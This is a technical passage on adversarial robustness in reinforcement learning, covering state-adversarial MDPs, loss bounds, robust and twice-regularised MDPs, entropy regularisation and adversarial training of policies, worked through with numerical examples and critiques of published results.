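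### The strongest adversary against a fixed policy

If the policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary MDP, as the last section explained. The policy's value under that adversary, $\tilde V$, therefore has its own Bellman equation:

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s\in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

The adversary picks the report with the worst consequences, and these include the effects of its own later attacks because $\tilde V$ is on both sides of the equation. Suppose the car from the first section goes straight when it seems to be in its lane and swerves when it seems to be on the verge, where swerving does no harm. One false report in the lane lowers the lane's value from 5 to 3. If the adversary can repeat the false report, the lane's value is 1 plus 0.8 times the verge's value. The verge's value is half the lane's,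 so the lane's value falls to 1.67.

The right-hand side of the equation turns any guess at the values into a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most 10, the new ones differ by at most 10γ, because taking minimums and averages can't widen the gap and multiplying by the discount factor γ shrinks it. This map is therefore a contraction, and applying it repeatedly converges to the equation's only solution from any first guess. With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 100 falls below 0.01 within about 920 rounds.

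It follows that a single deterministic adversary is the worst from every state. No single policy is guaranteed to be best for the agent from every state, because the agent, unlike the adversary, doesn't see the true state.

### An example with three states

Zhang and colleagues showed this with an example that has three states and two actions, staying and moving. Staying earns 0 in $S_1$ and 1 in $S_2$ or $S_3$. Moving takes the agent from $S_1$ to $S_2$, $S_2$ to $S_3$ and $S_3$ back to $S_1$, and earns 1 only on leaving $S_1$. (Their list of transitions contains misprints, but their values fit these rules.) Whatever the true state, the adversary may report any of the three. The discount factor is 0.99, so earning 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100.

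| Policy | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in $S_1$, otherwise stay, no adversary | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, strongest adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, strongest adversary | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move, strongest adversary | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin, strongest adversary | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best ordinary policy earns no reward under attack. When the agent is in $S_1$, the adversary reports $S_2$, so the agent stays and gets no reward. When it is in $S_2$ or $S_3$, the adversary reports $S_1$, so the agent moves and gets no reward.

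Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, so the adversary can always trigger the action that earns nothing. The other two ignore the report, but each does worse than the coin toss from at least one state. Tossing a coin helps because the agent's action then doesn't depend on the report, so the adversary gains nothing by lying. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, every random policy has a deterministic one that does at least as well from every state.

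### No policy is best from every state

A policy is stationary if it uses the same rule at every step, and Markov if that rule depends only on the current observation. Every ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions has a stationary Markov policy that is optimal from every state. Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP need not have one.

In the three-state example, always staying is worth 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, the most any policy can get. A policy that is best from every state must match this, so it must never move in $S_2$ or $S_3$. The adversary can make any report in those states, so the policy must stay whatever the report. It then earns nothing from $S_1$, where the coin toss is worth 50.

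The theorem still allows a best policy for a given starting state, or for given probabilities of starting in each state. With finitely many states and actions, the worst-case value varies continuously with the policy's action probabilities, so some stationary Markov policy attains the maximum. If the agent always starts in $S_1$, the best policy moves with a probability of about 0.1 whatever the report, and has a value of about 61. Varying the probability with the report can't help, because the adversary could always make the same report. If the agent always starts in $S_2$, the best policy is to stay. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best for every starting state.

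### How much value a policy can lose

Even without a best policy, one can ask how much an attack costs a given policy. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss by how far a false report can change the agent's behaviour. They measure the change by the total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. If a false report makes one action 1 percentage point more likely and another 1 point less likely, the distance is 0.01. The bound is

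$$\max_s\big[V^\pi(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big), \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that count. It is squared because the adversary can cause an error at any of those steps, and each error may spoil every later step.

To test the bound, suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 at every step until the agent takes a wrong action, then −1 at that step and every later step. The agent makes no errors when it sees the true state, but a false report of the state gives it a 1 per cent chance of taking the wrong action.

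| Discount factor | Bound on the loss | Actual loss for the machine | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.83 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 198 | 100.5 | 200 |

In the first row, the actual loss slightly exceeds the bound, so the published constant can't be quite right. The proof leaves out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the term for immediate rewards. Restoring it gives $\alpha = 2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the bounds become 2 and 200.

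The correction makes little practical difference. At a discount factor of 0.9, a distance of 0.01 guarantees that the policy keeps most of its value. At 0.99, the same distance guarantees practically nothing. The looseness of the bound is only part of the reason, because the actual loss in the machine example is half of the largest possible loss. To limit the loss to 2 out of 200, the distance would have to be at most 0.0001 in every state, including states the agent never visits in training.

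The theorem still gives a reason to prefer policies whose actions change little when the observation changes a little. Zhang and colleagues train policies with a penalty on this change. For policies with random actions, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in virtual adversarial training, because the total variation distance is never more than the square root of half the divergence. But a smooth policy can still perform poorly. The coin-toss policy has a distance of zero and the adversary cannot reduce its reward, yet without an adversary it earns half of what the best policy does.

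### Policies with memory

All the policies so far respond only to the current report. If an agent knows that it starts in $S_1$ and can count its steps, it can move once and then stay for ever. This policy is worth 100, and no false report can affect it. The best stationary Markov policy from $S_1$ is worth only 61.

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues gave a more general reason for using memory. If the adversary's rule is fixed, the agent receives each observation with a fixed probability in each state. The agent therefore faces a POMDP, where the best policy usually depends on past observations. In their grid with traps, a POMDP solver found a controller with eight memory states that almost cancelled the adversary's effect. However, that adversary had been optimised against the old policy, and a new one could be optimised against the controller.

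The 2020 paper left open whether memory could restore a policy that is best from every state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, used the same three states to prove that it can't. Such a policy would have to earn the full 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$ and at least 50 from $S_1$. Suppose it starts in $S_1$ and the adversary reports truthfully. To earn anything, the policy must at some point move after seeing only reports of $S_1$. If it starts in $S_3$ instead, the adversary can report $S_1$ just as many times. The policy then leaves $S_3$ with the same probability as it left $S_1$, and falls short of 100.

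The conflict between starting states is large. If the adversary reports $S_1$ at every step, the agent learns nothing from its observations. Any sequence of actions keeps the three possible starts in three different states, so at each step staying earns a total reward of 2 across the three, and moving earns 1. No policy can therefore have an average value above about 67 over the three starts, although a policy designed for one known start can reach 100.

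This depends on the agent not seeing its rewards, as Kaplowitz and colleagues assume. An agent that sees them could stay once and, if that earned nothing, move once and then stay. This policy has value 99 from $S_1$ and 100 from the other two states. It still isn't the best policy from every state, but its value is at most 1 below the best.

### Equilibria for a given start

Kaplowitz and colleagues also proved that once the starting distribution is fixed, an agent with memory does have a best policy against the worst adversary. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary gains whatever the agent loses. The agent's best policies are exactly those that belong to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. If the game has finitely many steps, each side has finitely many complete plans, and von Neumann's minimax theorem gives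 an equilibrium in random mixtures of plans. For an infinite game, they take the limit of increasingly long finite games, which works because discounting makes distant steps negligible.

To compute such an equilibrium, they split each step in two, so that the adversary first chooses a report and the agent then chooses an action. An existing solver could already handle games in this form. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the game's value and narrows the gap between them until it is as small as the user wants.

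Memory can help either the agent or the adversary. If the agent has memory, the adversary may need it too, because the adversary's best report can depend on what the agent has already seen and done. In a small two-step game, the agent's value is 0.25 if neither has memory and 0 if both do, because an adversary with memory can adapt its second report to the agent's first action.

In the Atari game Freeway, memory helped the agent. Kaplowitz and colleagues limited the game to 12 decisions, each repeated for 30 frames. At first the adversary could do no harm, because the game always started in the same way and a fixed sequence of actions was optimal. They therefore started the agent from one of two screens that the adversary could make it confuse. The value was 0.857 without an adversary, about 0.759 with one when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did, so memory recovered more than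 half of the loss.

The number of possible histories limits the method. On randomly generated games, every two extra steps multiplied the solving time by 20 to 30, and a ten-step game took over half an hour to solve. By comparison, a simulated robot takes hundreds of steps in an episode.

### Perturbations that leave the best action unchanged

In the three-state example, the adversary can report a state where a different action is best. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, ruled this out by assuming that every state in $B(s)$ has the same best actions as $s$. The ordinary optimal policy is then also optimal under attack from every state, because any report leads it to an action that is best in the true state. Robustness therefore doesn't require giving up reward. In classification, the corresponding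 assumption is that ε is too small to change the true label.

Li and colleagues argue that exceptions are rare enough to ignore. They prove that every exception lies within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where the optimal Q-function jumps, and they estimate the volume of such states as about $\varepsilon^d$ when a state is described by $d$ numbers. But the boundary between regions with different best actions is usually a line or a surface, and that estimate is right only for isolated points. If a line crosses a square with sides of length 1, the strip within 0.01 of it covers about 2 per cent of the square, whereas the estimate gives $0.01^2$, or 0.01 per cent.

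A policy may also spend much of its time in that strip. When an agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, the best push changes direction near the upright position, where a good policy keeps the pole. In such a task the Q-function probably varies smoothly, so the wrong push does little harm at first, but an adversary that keeps causing it may do more. The theorem holds under its assumption, but it doesn't determine how much harm an attack near a boundary can do.

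Li and colleagues also propose a reason why deep Q-networks are fragile even though they aim at the optimal policy. Training makes the error of the estimated Q-values small on average, but robustness requires it to be small everywhere. Suppose states lie between 0 and 1, and the network chooses the wrong action only on 50 evenly spaced intervals, each a millionth wide. These intervals cover just 0.005 per cent of states, but every state is within 0.01 of one of them, so an adversary that can shift the observed state by 0.01 can always cause an error. Li and colleagues proved that, for some MDP, such Q-functions exist however small the average error is, but not if the largest error is small enough. Like the "pockets" once proposed for image classifiers, this construction shows that such errors are possible, but not that training produces them.

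### Keeping several policies

A policy that is best against the worst adversary can be needlessly cautious when the attack is weak or absent. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) therefore let the agent prepare several policies and switch between them from episode to episode based on its rewards. They measure success by regret, which is how much less total reward the agent receives than the best single policy would have received against the same sequence of adversaries.

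No algorithm can always keep regret low within a reasonable number of episodes if regret is measured against the best of all possible policies. Liu and colleagues proved this even for an adversary with only one false report available in each state. Their proof uses pairs of states with very different rewards and transitions, so it may not apply where nearby states behave alike.

Comparing the agent only with a small set of $K$ prepared policies makes the problem manageable. A standard algorithm picks a policy at random for each episode and gives more weight to those that have earned more. With $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, its average regret over $T$ episodes is at most

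$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}.$$

With five policies, 1,000 steps and 800 episodes, this guarantees an average return within about 200 of the best policy's, out of a maximum of 1,000. Halving this gap takes four times as many episodes.

The guarantee is useful only if the set contains a good policy for every adversary. Suppose policy A earns 10 without an attack and 2 under a strong one, B earns 6 and 5, and C earns 7 and 3. An agent that maximises only its worst-case return picks B and earns 4 less than A when nobody attacks. C is better than A under attack and better than B without one, but choosing A or B by a coin toss earns 8 and 3.5 on average, which beats C in both cases. Liu and colleagues call policies like C dominated, and the set can leave them out. Their method adds one policy per round, choosing the one that beats every mixture of the existing policies by the most against some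 adversary. They proved that this stops after finitely many rounds with a set as close to complete as the user wants.

A finite set of policies may still have to be very large. Liu and colleagues constructed a problem with only two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies, where $H$ is the number of steps, falls short by at least a quarter of a unit of reward against some adversary. For 20 steps, that means over a million policies. But on four simulated robots, three or fewer policies were enough to improve on earlier methods. Against attackers that didn't change, the algorithm found the best policy in its set within 800 episodes. The approach is of little use where hundreds of bad episodes would be unacceptable, and an attacker who changes tactics every few hundred episodes could make the earlier rewards a poor guide.

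### Weaker adversaries and longer guarantees

Some results from 2026 avoid these difficulties by limiting the perturbations more tightly. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies how far a sensor's error rates can change before a policy loses more than a set amount of value. The policies have a finite memory, but the sensor's errors must not depend on its contents. This assumption suits a sensor that wears out, but not an adversary that uses the agent's history to time its false reports.

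*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) studies policies that add Gaussian noise to each observation before acting, and gives the adversary one budget for the whole episode. A shared budget helps because it limits the attack's total effect, however long the episode lasts. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the squared lengths of the perturbations add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between episodes with and without the attack is at most $\varepsilon^2/2\sigma^2$, so their total variation distance is at most $\varepsilon/2\sigma$. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the attack can lower the expected return by at most 5 per cent of its range.

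The adversaries in the last section had a separate budget for every step. With a radius of 0.1 per step, the squared lengths can add up to 4 over 400 steps, which has the same effect as a shared budget of ε = 2. The limit on the loss is then 100 per cent of the range, so it guarantees nothing.

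## Uncertain rewards and dynamics: when a robust policy is a regularised policy

A policy that sees the true state can still fail if the world differs from its designers' model. Robust MDPs describe this kind of uncertainty, and in them an adversary is exactly equivalent to a penalty, as it was for some linear models.

### Robust MDPs and rectangular sets

Engineers usually have to estimate an MDP from data, and the estimates contain errors. In two papers from 2005, Iyengar, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, dealt with this by replacing the single estimated model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal U$ of possible rewards $r$ and transition probabilities $P$. A policy's robust value is its value under the worst member of the set:

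$$V^\pi_{\mathcal U}(s) = \min_{(P,r)\in\,\mathcal U} V^\pi_{P,r}(s).$$

Suppose the car from the first section always goes straight, and we know from the data only that its chance of getting off the verge is between 0.15 and 0.35 per step. In the worst case, this chance is 0.15, which lowers the verge's value from 2.5 to about 1.9.

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the worst case can be chosen separately for each state. The robust value then has its own Bellman equation:

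$$V(s) = \min_{(P,r)\in\,\mathcal U_s} \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big],$$

where $\mathcal U_s$ contains the possible rewards and transition probabilities in state $s$. The adversary can make every state as bad as possible at once, because harming the agent in one state never restricts what it can do in another. The equation can therefore be solved one state at a time, and repeating the calculation converges for the same reason as in the last section.

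If the set links the states, a choice by the adversary that harms the agent in one state may help it in another. The adversary's best compromise then depends on how often the policy visits each state, which depends in turn on what the policy does in the other states. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that a robust policy can be computed in polynomial time for rectangular sets under mild conditions, but that the problem can be NP-hard without rectangularity, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

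### Uncertain rewards are a penalty on the policy

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, first fix the transition probabilities and let only the rewards vary. In state $s$, the adversary adds a vector $\rho$, with one entry for each action, to the estimated rewards $r_0$. It picks $\rho$ from a set $\mathcal R_s$, knowing the policy's action probabilities $\pi_s$ but not which action the policy will draw. The expected reward changes by $\pi_s^\top\rho$, so the worst change is

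$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal R_s}\pi_s^\top\rho = -\sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s), \qquad \text{where } \sigma_{\mathcal R}(y) = \max_{\rho\in\mathcal R} \rho^\top y.$$

The function σ is the set's support function, which measures how far the set extends in a given direction. Nothing else in the Bellman equation changes, so the robust value satisfies

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r_0(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big] - \sigma_{\mathcal R_s}(-\pi_s),$$

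where $P_0$ is the known transition model. This is an ordinary MDP with a penalty on the policy. If $\mathcal R_s$ is a ball of radius $\varepsilon_r$ in some norm, the penalty is $\varepsilon_r$ times the dual norm of $\pi_s$. The calculation is the one from linear regression, with action probabilities in place of weights and rewards in place of features.

Suppose there is one state and two actions, with rewards 1 and 0.8, and the adversary may change the rewards by a vector of ℓ2 length 0.5. If the policy always takes the better action, the adversary changes only that action's reward, lowering it to 0.5. If the policy chooses each action half the time, the adversary does the most damage by lowering each reward by 0.354. The policy then earns 0.9 − 0.354 = 0.546 on average. The best mixture takes the better action about 65 per cent of the time and guarantees an average of 0.561.

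Always taking the better action gives the best guarantee up to a radius of 0.2, the difference between the two rewards. Beyond that, mixing the two actions gives a better guarantee, and the best mixture moves towards equal probabilities as the radius grows.

The shape of the set matters as much as its size:

| Limit on the change in rewards | Penalty | Guarantee, always the better action | Guarantee, equal mixture |
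|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm at most 0.5 | 0.5 × largest action probability | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| ℓ2 norm at most 0.5 | 0.5 × ℓ2 norm of the probabilities | 0.5 | 0.546 |
| Each reward by at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the adversary can lower both rewards by the full 0.5, so mixing only lowers the average. The penalty is 0.5 times the ℓ1 norm of the action probabilities. That norm is always 1, so the penalty is the same for every policy and has no regularising effect on the choice of action. In general, if the set bounds the reward of each state and action separately, the robust problem is an ordinary MDP with every reward at its lowest permitted value, so it has a deterministic best policy.

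For ℓ2 balls, Derman and colleagues also derive a gradient for learning the robust policy. It subtracts $\varepsilon_r\pi(a|s)/\|\pi_s\|_2$ from each action's Q-value, so more probable actions get larger deductions. The learner needs samples only from the estimated model, not from every model in the set.

### Uncertain transitions add a penalty on the value

Now suppose the adversary can also change the transition probabilities out of state $s$, by a matrix of numbers whose ℓ2 length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most $\varepsilon_P$. The harm depends on how valuable the possible next states are, so the value function enters the penalty:

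$$\|\pi_s\|_2\,\big(\varepsilon_r + \gamma\,\varepsilon_P\|V\|_2\big).$$

Here $\|V\|_2$ is the norm of the vector of all the states' values. Derman and colleagues call an MDP with this penalty twice regularised, or R², because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. The value already appeared on both sides of the equation, and now it also appears in the penalty that lowers it.

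The penalty can greatly overstate the danger, because the ball includes changes that produce invalid probabilities. In the car example, the lane is worth 5 and the verge 2.5, so $\|V\|_2$ is 5.6. With $\varepsilon_P = 0.05$, the adversary can lower the expected value of the next state by 0.28, but only by reducing the probabilities of both states. If the probabilities must add up to 1, it can move at most 0.035 of probability from the lane to the verge, which lowers the expected value by only 0.09.

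The gap depends on the general level of rewards. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the car's best policy, and the true loss from the attack is still 0.09. But the values rise to 55 and 52.5, and the loss calculated with the ball rises to 3.8. Kumar and colleagues (2022) restricted the set to valid probabilities, which gives less cautious policies but takes more computing.

The theory also limits the radius. For the repeated calculation to converge, Derman and colleagues require $\varepsilon_P$ to be below

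$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of states. With γ = 0.99, that is 0.002 for 25 states and 0.0001 for 10,000. If the limit on the transitions uses the ℓ1 norm instead, the number of states drops out.

They impose another condition to ensure that raising one state's value never lowers another's. They state it using a minimum over pairs of non-negative vectors of length one, which equals the smallest transition probability out of the state. The condition, whose meaning they found unclear, therefore requires that the adversary be unable to make any probability negative. In a grid where an agent can only step to a neighbouring cell, most transition probabilities are zero, so the condition rules out every positive radius.

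### Experiments with twice-regularised policies

The main practical advantage of the penalty is speed. On a grid of 25 cells, Derman and colleagues compared ordinary planning with R² planning and with robust planning that solves a minimisation problem at every update. Evaluating a fixed policy took 0.008 seconds with ordinary planning, 0.02 with R² and 54.8 with robust planning. R² and robust planning gave the same values, as the theorem implies. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with R² and about 100 to 120 with robust planning. Faster robust algorithms exist for particular norms, and R²'s speed advantage over those would be smaller.

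*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to learning without a model. Its R² version of Q-learning subtracts the penalty from the reward at each update and provably converges to the robust Q-function. In a simulated Mars rover task on a grid of 100 cells, R² and ordinary Q-learning took less than 4 seconds to learn a good policy, while robust Q-learning took more than two minutes. When the researchers then made more of the rover's moves random, the R² and robust policies lost less reward than the ordinary one. The paper also corrects a mistake in one of the 2021 proofs, which doesn't affect the results.

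They also trained deep Q-networks to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a two-link arm and drive an underpowered car up a hill, with five random seeds for each method. After training, they varied physical properties such as gravity. The R² networks did about as well as the robust ones, and both usually did better than ordinary networks, though not when the pole's mass changed. One learning step took about 0.8 milliseconds with R², 7.5 with the robust method and 0.25 with the ordinary one.

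It's not clear why the penalty helped. In these experiments, each state and action had its own uncertainty set, and all the sets had the same radii, so the penalty subtracted the same amount, $\varepsilon_r + \gamma\varepsilon_P\|V\|_2$, for every state and action. It therefore can't discourage risky moves more than safe ones. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, but it favours finishing sooner in a task that can end. The gains may come from this preference for finishing sooner or from side effects on learning.

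### Are entropy-regularised policies already robust?

Many reinforcement learning algorithms also regularise the policy, but mainly to keep it exploring. Maximum-entropy methods such as soft actor-critic reward randomness by adding a bonus at each step, equal to λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, $-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$. The entropy is largest when all actions are equally likely. If two actions are worth 1 and 0.8, the best policy takes the better action 88 per cent of the time when λ = 0.1 and 55 per cent of the time when λ = 1.

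Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that such an objective equals a problem with an adversary who may choose any reward $r'$ but pays a price for departing from the true one. For soft actor-critic, the price is

$$\lambda\,\max_s\Big[\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a e^{(r(s,a)-r'(s,a))/\lambda} - 1\Big],$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions and λ = 0.1, lowering one reward by 0.1 costs the adversary 0.09, and lowering it by 0.3 costs 0.95. The adversary therefore prefers small changes.

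They also show that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's chosen reward, but so is every other policy. That reward is $V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$, which makes every action in a state equally good. In the example with λ = 0.1, the adversary lowers the better reward from 1 to 0.943 and raises the other from 0.8 to 0.943. Brekelmans and colleagues, in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), similarly find that the worst-case change equals each action's advantage, its Q-value minus the value of the state.

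A more useful result in the same paper is a guarantee for a whole set of rewards. For any reward in the set, the policy earns at least the value of the regularised objective under the original reward. With one state, and with the entropy measured relative to that of a uniform policy, one such set contains every $r'$ for which

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a e^{(r(a)-r'(a))/\lambda} \le 1.$$

No reward in this set can fall by more than $\lambda\log|A|$. With two actions, that is 0.07 for λ = 0.1 and 0.69 for λ = 1. The adversary also can't lower one reward without raising another, so the guarantee doesn't cover cases where every reward falls. For λ = 0.1, the entropy-regularised policy guarantees 0.943, compared with 0.931 for always taking the better action. For λ = 1, the figures are 0.905 and 0.307.

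Derman and colleagues obtain the entropy bonus from a different set, in which the adversary must raise the reward of each action by at least $\log(1/\pi(a|s))$. This reproduces the bonus exactly but doesn't describe a plausible error in the rewards. The set also depends on the policy, so each policy faces a different adversary. Derman and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that the sets of Brekelmans and colleagues give the same worst-case rewards but are larger, which could make policies too cautious when the solution is only approximate.

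Uncertain transitions are harder for entropy to handle. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a lower bound on the return under changed dynamics, but only if the policy trains on a more pessimistic reward than the one it is meant to earn. For an episode of $T$ steps and positive rewards, the pessimistic reward is

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + \mathcal H[s'|s,a],$$

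where $\mathcal H[s'|s,a]$ is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes very small rewards count heavily, and the entropy term favours places where the dynamics are already random, which an adversary can exploit less. Computing it requires some knowledge of the dynamics, unless they are equally random everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the policy is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

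They give the adversary a budget for changing the dynamics and show that this budget is at least as large as the policy's entropy, summed over the episode. A higher λ should therefore protect against larger changes. But their measure of change isn't zero for the original dynamics. With two actions and ten possible next states, it is log 20, or 3.0, per step, while the policy's entropy is at most log 2, or 0.69. The entropy bound alone therefore doesn't show that even the original dynamics fall within the budget.

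Their experiments give more direct evidence. They trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. The ordinary policy had learnt a single route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum-entropy policy had learnt many routes and often got around it. This robustness appeared only when λ was relatively large.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that every robust-reward problem has a maximum-entropy equivalent, with the reward set to $\log\pi^*(a|s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the robust policy. For the ℓ2 ball in the earlier example, rewards of −0.43 and −1.04 with λ = 1 reproduce the best mixture of 65 and 35 per cent. But one has to know the robust policy to work out these rewards, so the equivalence doesn't save the work of finding it.

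### When rectangular sets are too pessimistic

A rectangular set allows errors in different states to vary independently, although they often have a common cause. Suppose a boat crosses a lake and returns, and the wind is either northerly or southerly all day. The leg against the wind takes three hours and the leg with it takes one, so the round trip always takes four. A rectangular set includes the case where the wind is against the boat on both legs, so the worst case is six hours. A robust planner would then choose a road that takes five hours, even though the boat always takes four.

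A smaller set would make the planner less cautious, but might not cover the real wind on a single leg. Mannor and colleagues (2012, 2016) and Goyal and Grand-Clément (2022) instead found some kinds of linked sets for which the planning problem can still be solved efficiently. The penalties of Derman and colleagues don't apply to such sets, because their derivation treats each state separately.

### Why the equivalence does not cover false observations

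Derman and colleagues leave adversarial observations out of scope, and there is a basic obstacle to including them. Their penalty in a state depends on the policy's action probabilities in that state and on the value function, so they can optimise the policy one state at a time and obtain a single policy that is best from every state. In a state-adversarial MDP, however, the harm in one state depends on what the policy does in the states that the adversary can report instead. Zhang and colleagues' three-state example has no policy that is best from every state, so no penalty of Derman and colleagues' kind can reproduce it.

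Entropy regularisation can still help against false observations, because it makes the policy's actions depend less on its observations. In the three-state example, each state has one action that earns 1 and one that earns 0, and all three states have the same value under the entropy-regularised objective. The regularised policy therefore takes the rewarding action with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\lambda})$ when it observes the true state. With a false observation, the adversary can always make it take the other action with that same probability.

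| Entropy coefficient λ | Return without an adversary | Return under the strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100 | less than 0.01 |
| 1 | 73 | 27 |
| Very large | 50 | 50 |

With λ = 0.1, the policy is nearly optimal without an adversary but gets almost no reward under attack. A larger λ protects the policy only by moving it closer to the coin toss.

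## Training policies against perturbed observations

Adversarial training of a classifier perturbs each training input and keeps its label. The first defences for policies did much the same with observations and gave little protection.

### Attacked observations as training data

A deep Q-network stores its past steps in a replay buffer and learns from random batches of them. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir attacked frames during play, so that perturbed frames entered the buffer. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2020 that this raised the Pong score under attack from −21 to only −5, on a scale from −21 to 21. They tried the method too, attacking half of the training frames, and tested the networks with ten-step PGD at a radius of 1/255. The clean score fell from 21 to 10.1 in Pong and from 34 to 25.4 in Freeway, and under attack both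 networks still got the lowest possible score.

PPO did even worse at first. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on simulated robots and attacked half of the training steps, its clean score fell from 3,168 to 174 in Hopper and from 4,620 to −11 in Walker2d. The collapse isn't inevitable, since in 2021 they reported clean scores of 2,755 and 4,058 for the same kind of training. But under the strongest of six attacks, these policies scored 291 and 733, while ordinary PPO policies scored 636 and 1,086.

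### Why the method carries over badly

A slightly perturbed picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so a classifier always has a correct label to learn from. A Q-network's training target is the reward plus the discounted value that the network itself assigns to the next observation. If the attack perturbs that observation, the target can be wrong too.

Fischer and colleagues (2019) got around the lack of labels by treating a Q-network's actions as labels and training another network to predict them, using a defence designed for classifiers. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 comparison, this method scored 18.1 in Pong and 32.5 in Freeway under a four-step attack, nearly as much as without the attack. But in BankHeist it scored only 239 on clean frames, against 1,308 for an ordinary Q-network, so missing labels are probably only part of the problem.

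Attacks during training can also make success too rare to learn from. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after ten correct actions in a row. If it chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds in about 11 per cent of its attempts. An attack that lowers its accuracy to 50 per cent reduces this to about one in a thousand.

A policy's training data depend on its actions, whereas a classifier's training images stay the same however badly it performs. Under the attack on the car from the first section, 29 per cent of the data would come from the verge, which an unattacked car that starts in its lane and goes straight would never reach. As the policy learns to withstand the attack, that share changes again, and the network has to fit a new mixture of situations.

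The attack also targets a policy that keeps changing. Early in training, the value estimates that guide the attack are poor, so its perturbations may do little harm. Later, the buffer contains frames that were perturbed to fool older versions of the network and may no longer fool the current one. Adversarial training of classifiers avoids outdated perturbations by computing a new one each time an image is used.

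Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't separate these effects. In 2021 they mainly blamed the attacks, which followed the gradient of a value estimate and were too weak to prepare a policy for stronger ones. For Atari games, they thought the main weakness was probably the network's sensitivity to its input, which a penalty controls more directly.

### A penalty on changes of action

In the methods from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, the agent acts on true observations during training, and a penalty discourages policies whose actions would change if those observations were perturbed. They penalise this change because their bound on the value lost to an attack grows with it.

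For robots, a PPO policy draws each action from a normal distribution around an average $\mu(s)$. If every component of the action has standard deviation σ, the robust version, SA-PPO, minimises

$$L_{\text{PPO}} + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \frac{\|\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\|_2^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over the states that the agent visited, and κ sets how much the penalty counts. Suppose the average torque on a joint is 0.5 for the true observation and 0.7 for the worst false one. If σ is 0.2, the change is one standard deviation, and this state adds κ/2 to the loss.

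As in virtual adversarial training, the gradient of the penalty is zero at the true observation, so a search that starts there can't move. Adding random noise to each gradient step gets the search moving, but the search can still miss the worst observation and underestimate the penalty. As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues use convex relaxation, which computes an upper bound on the penalty without a search.

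Bounding each unit separately can overestimate a network's maximum output. In a small example, a network outputs the sum of two ReLU units, $\max(x_1-x_2, 0)$ and $\max(x_2-x_1, 0)$. The true observation is (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0, and the adversary may change each number by up to 0.1. The difference $d = x_1-x_2$ can then be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Each unit can reach 0.2, so adding their separate limits gives an upper bound of 0.4. But the two units are never active together, so the true maximum is 0.2.

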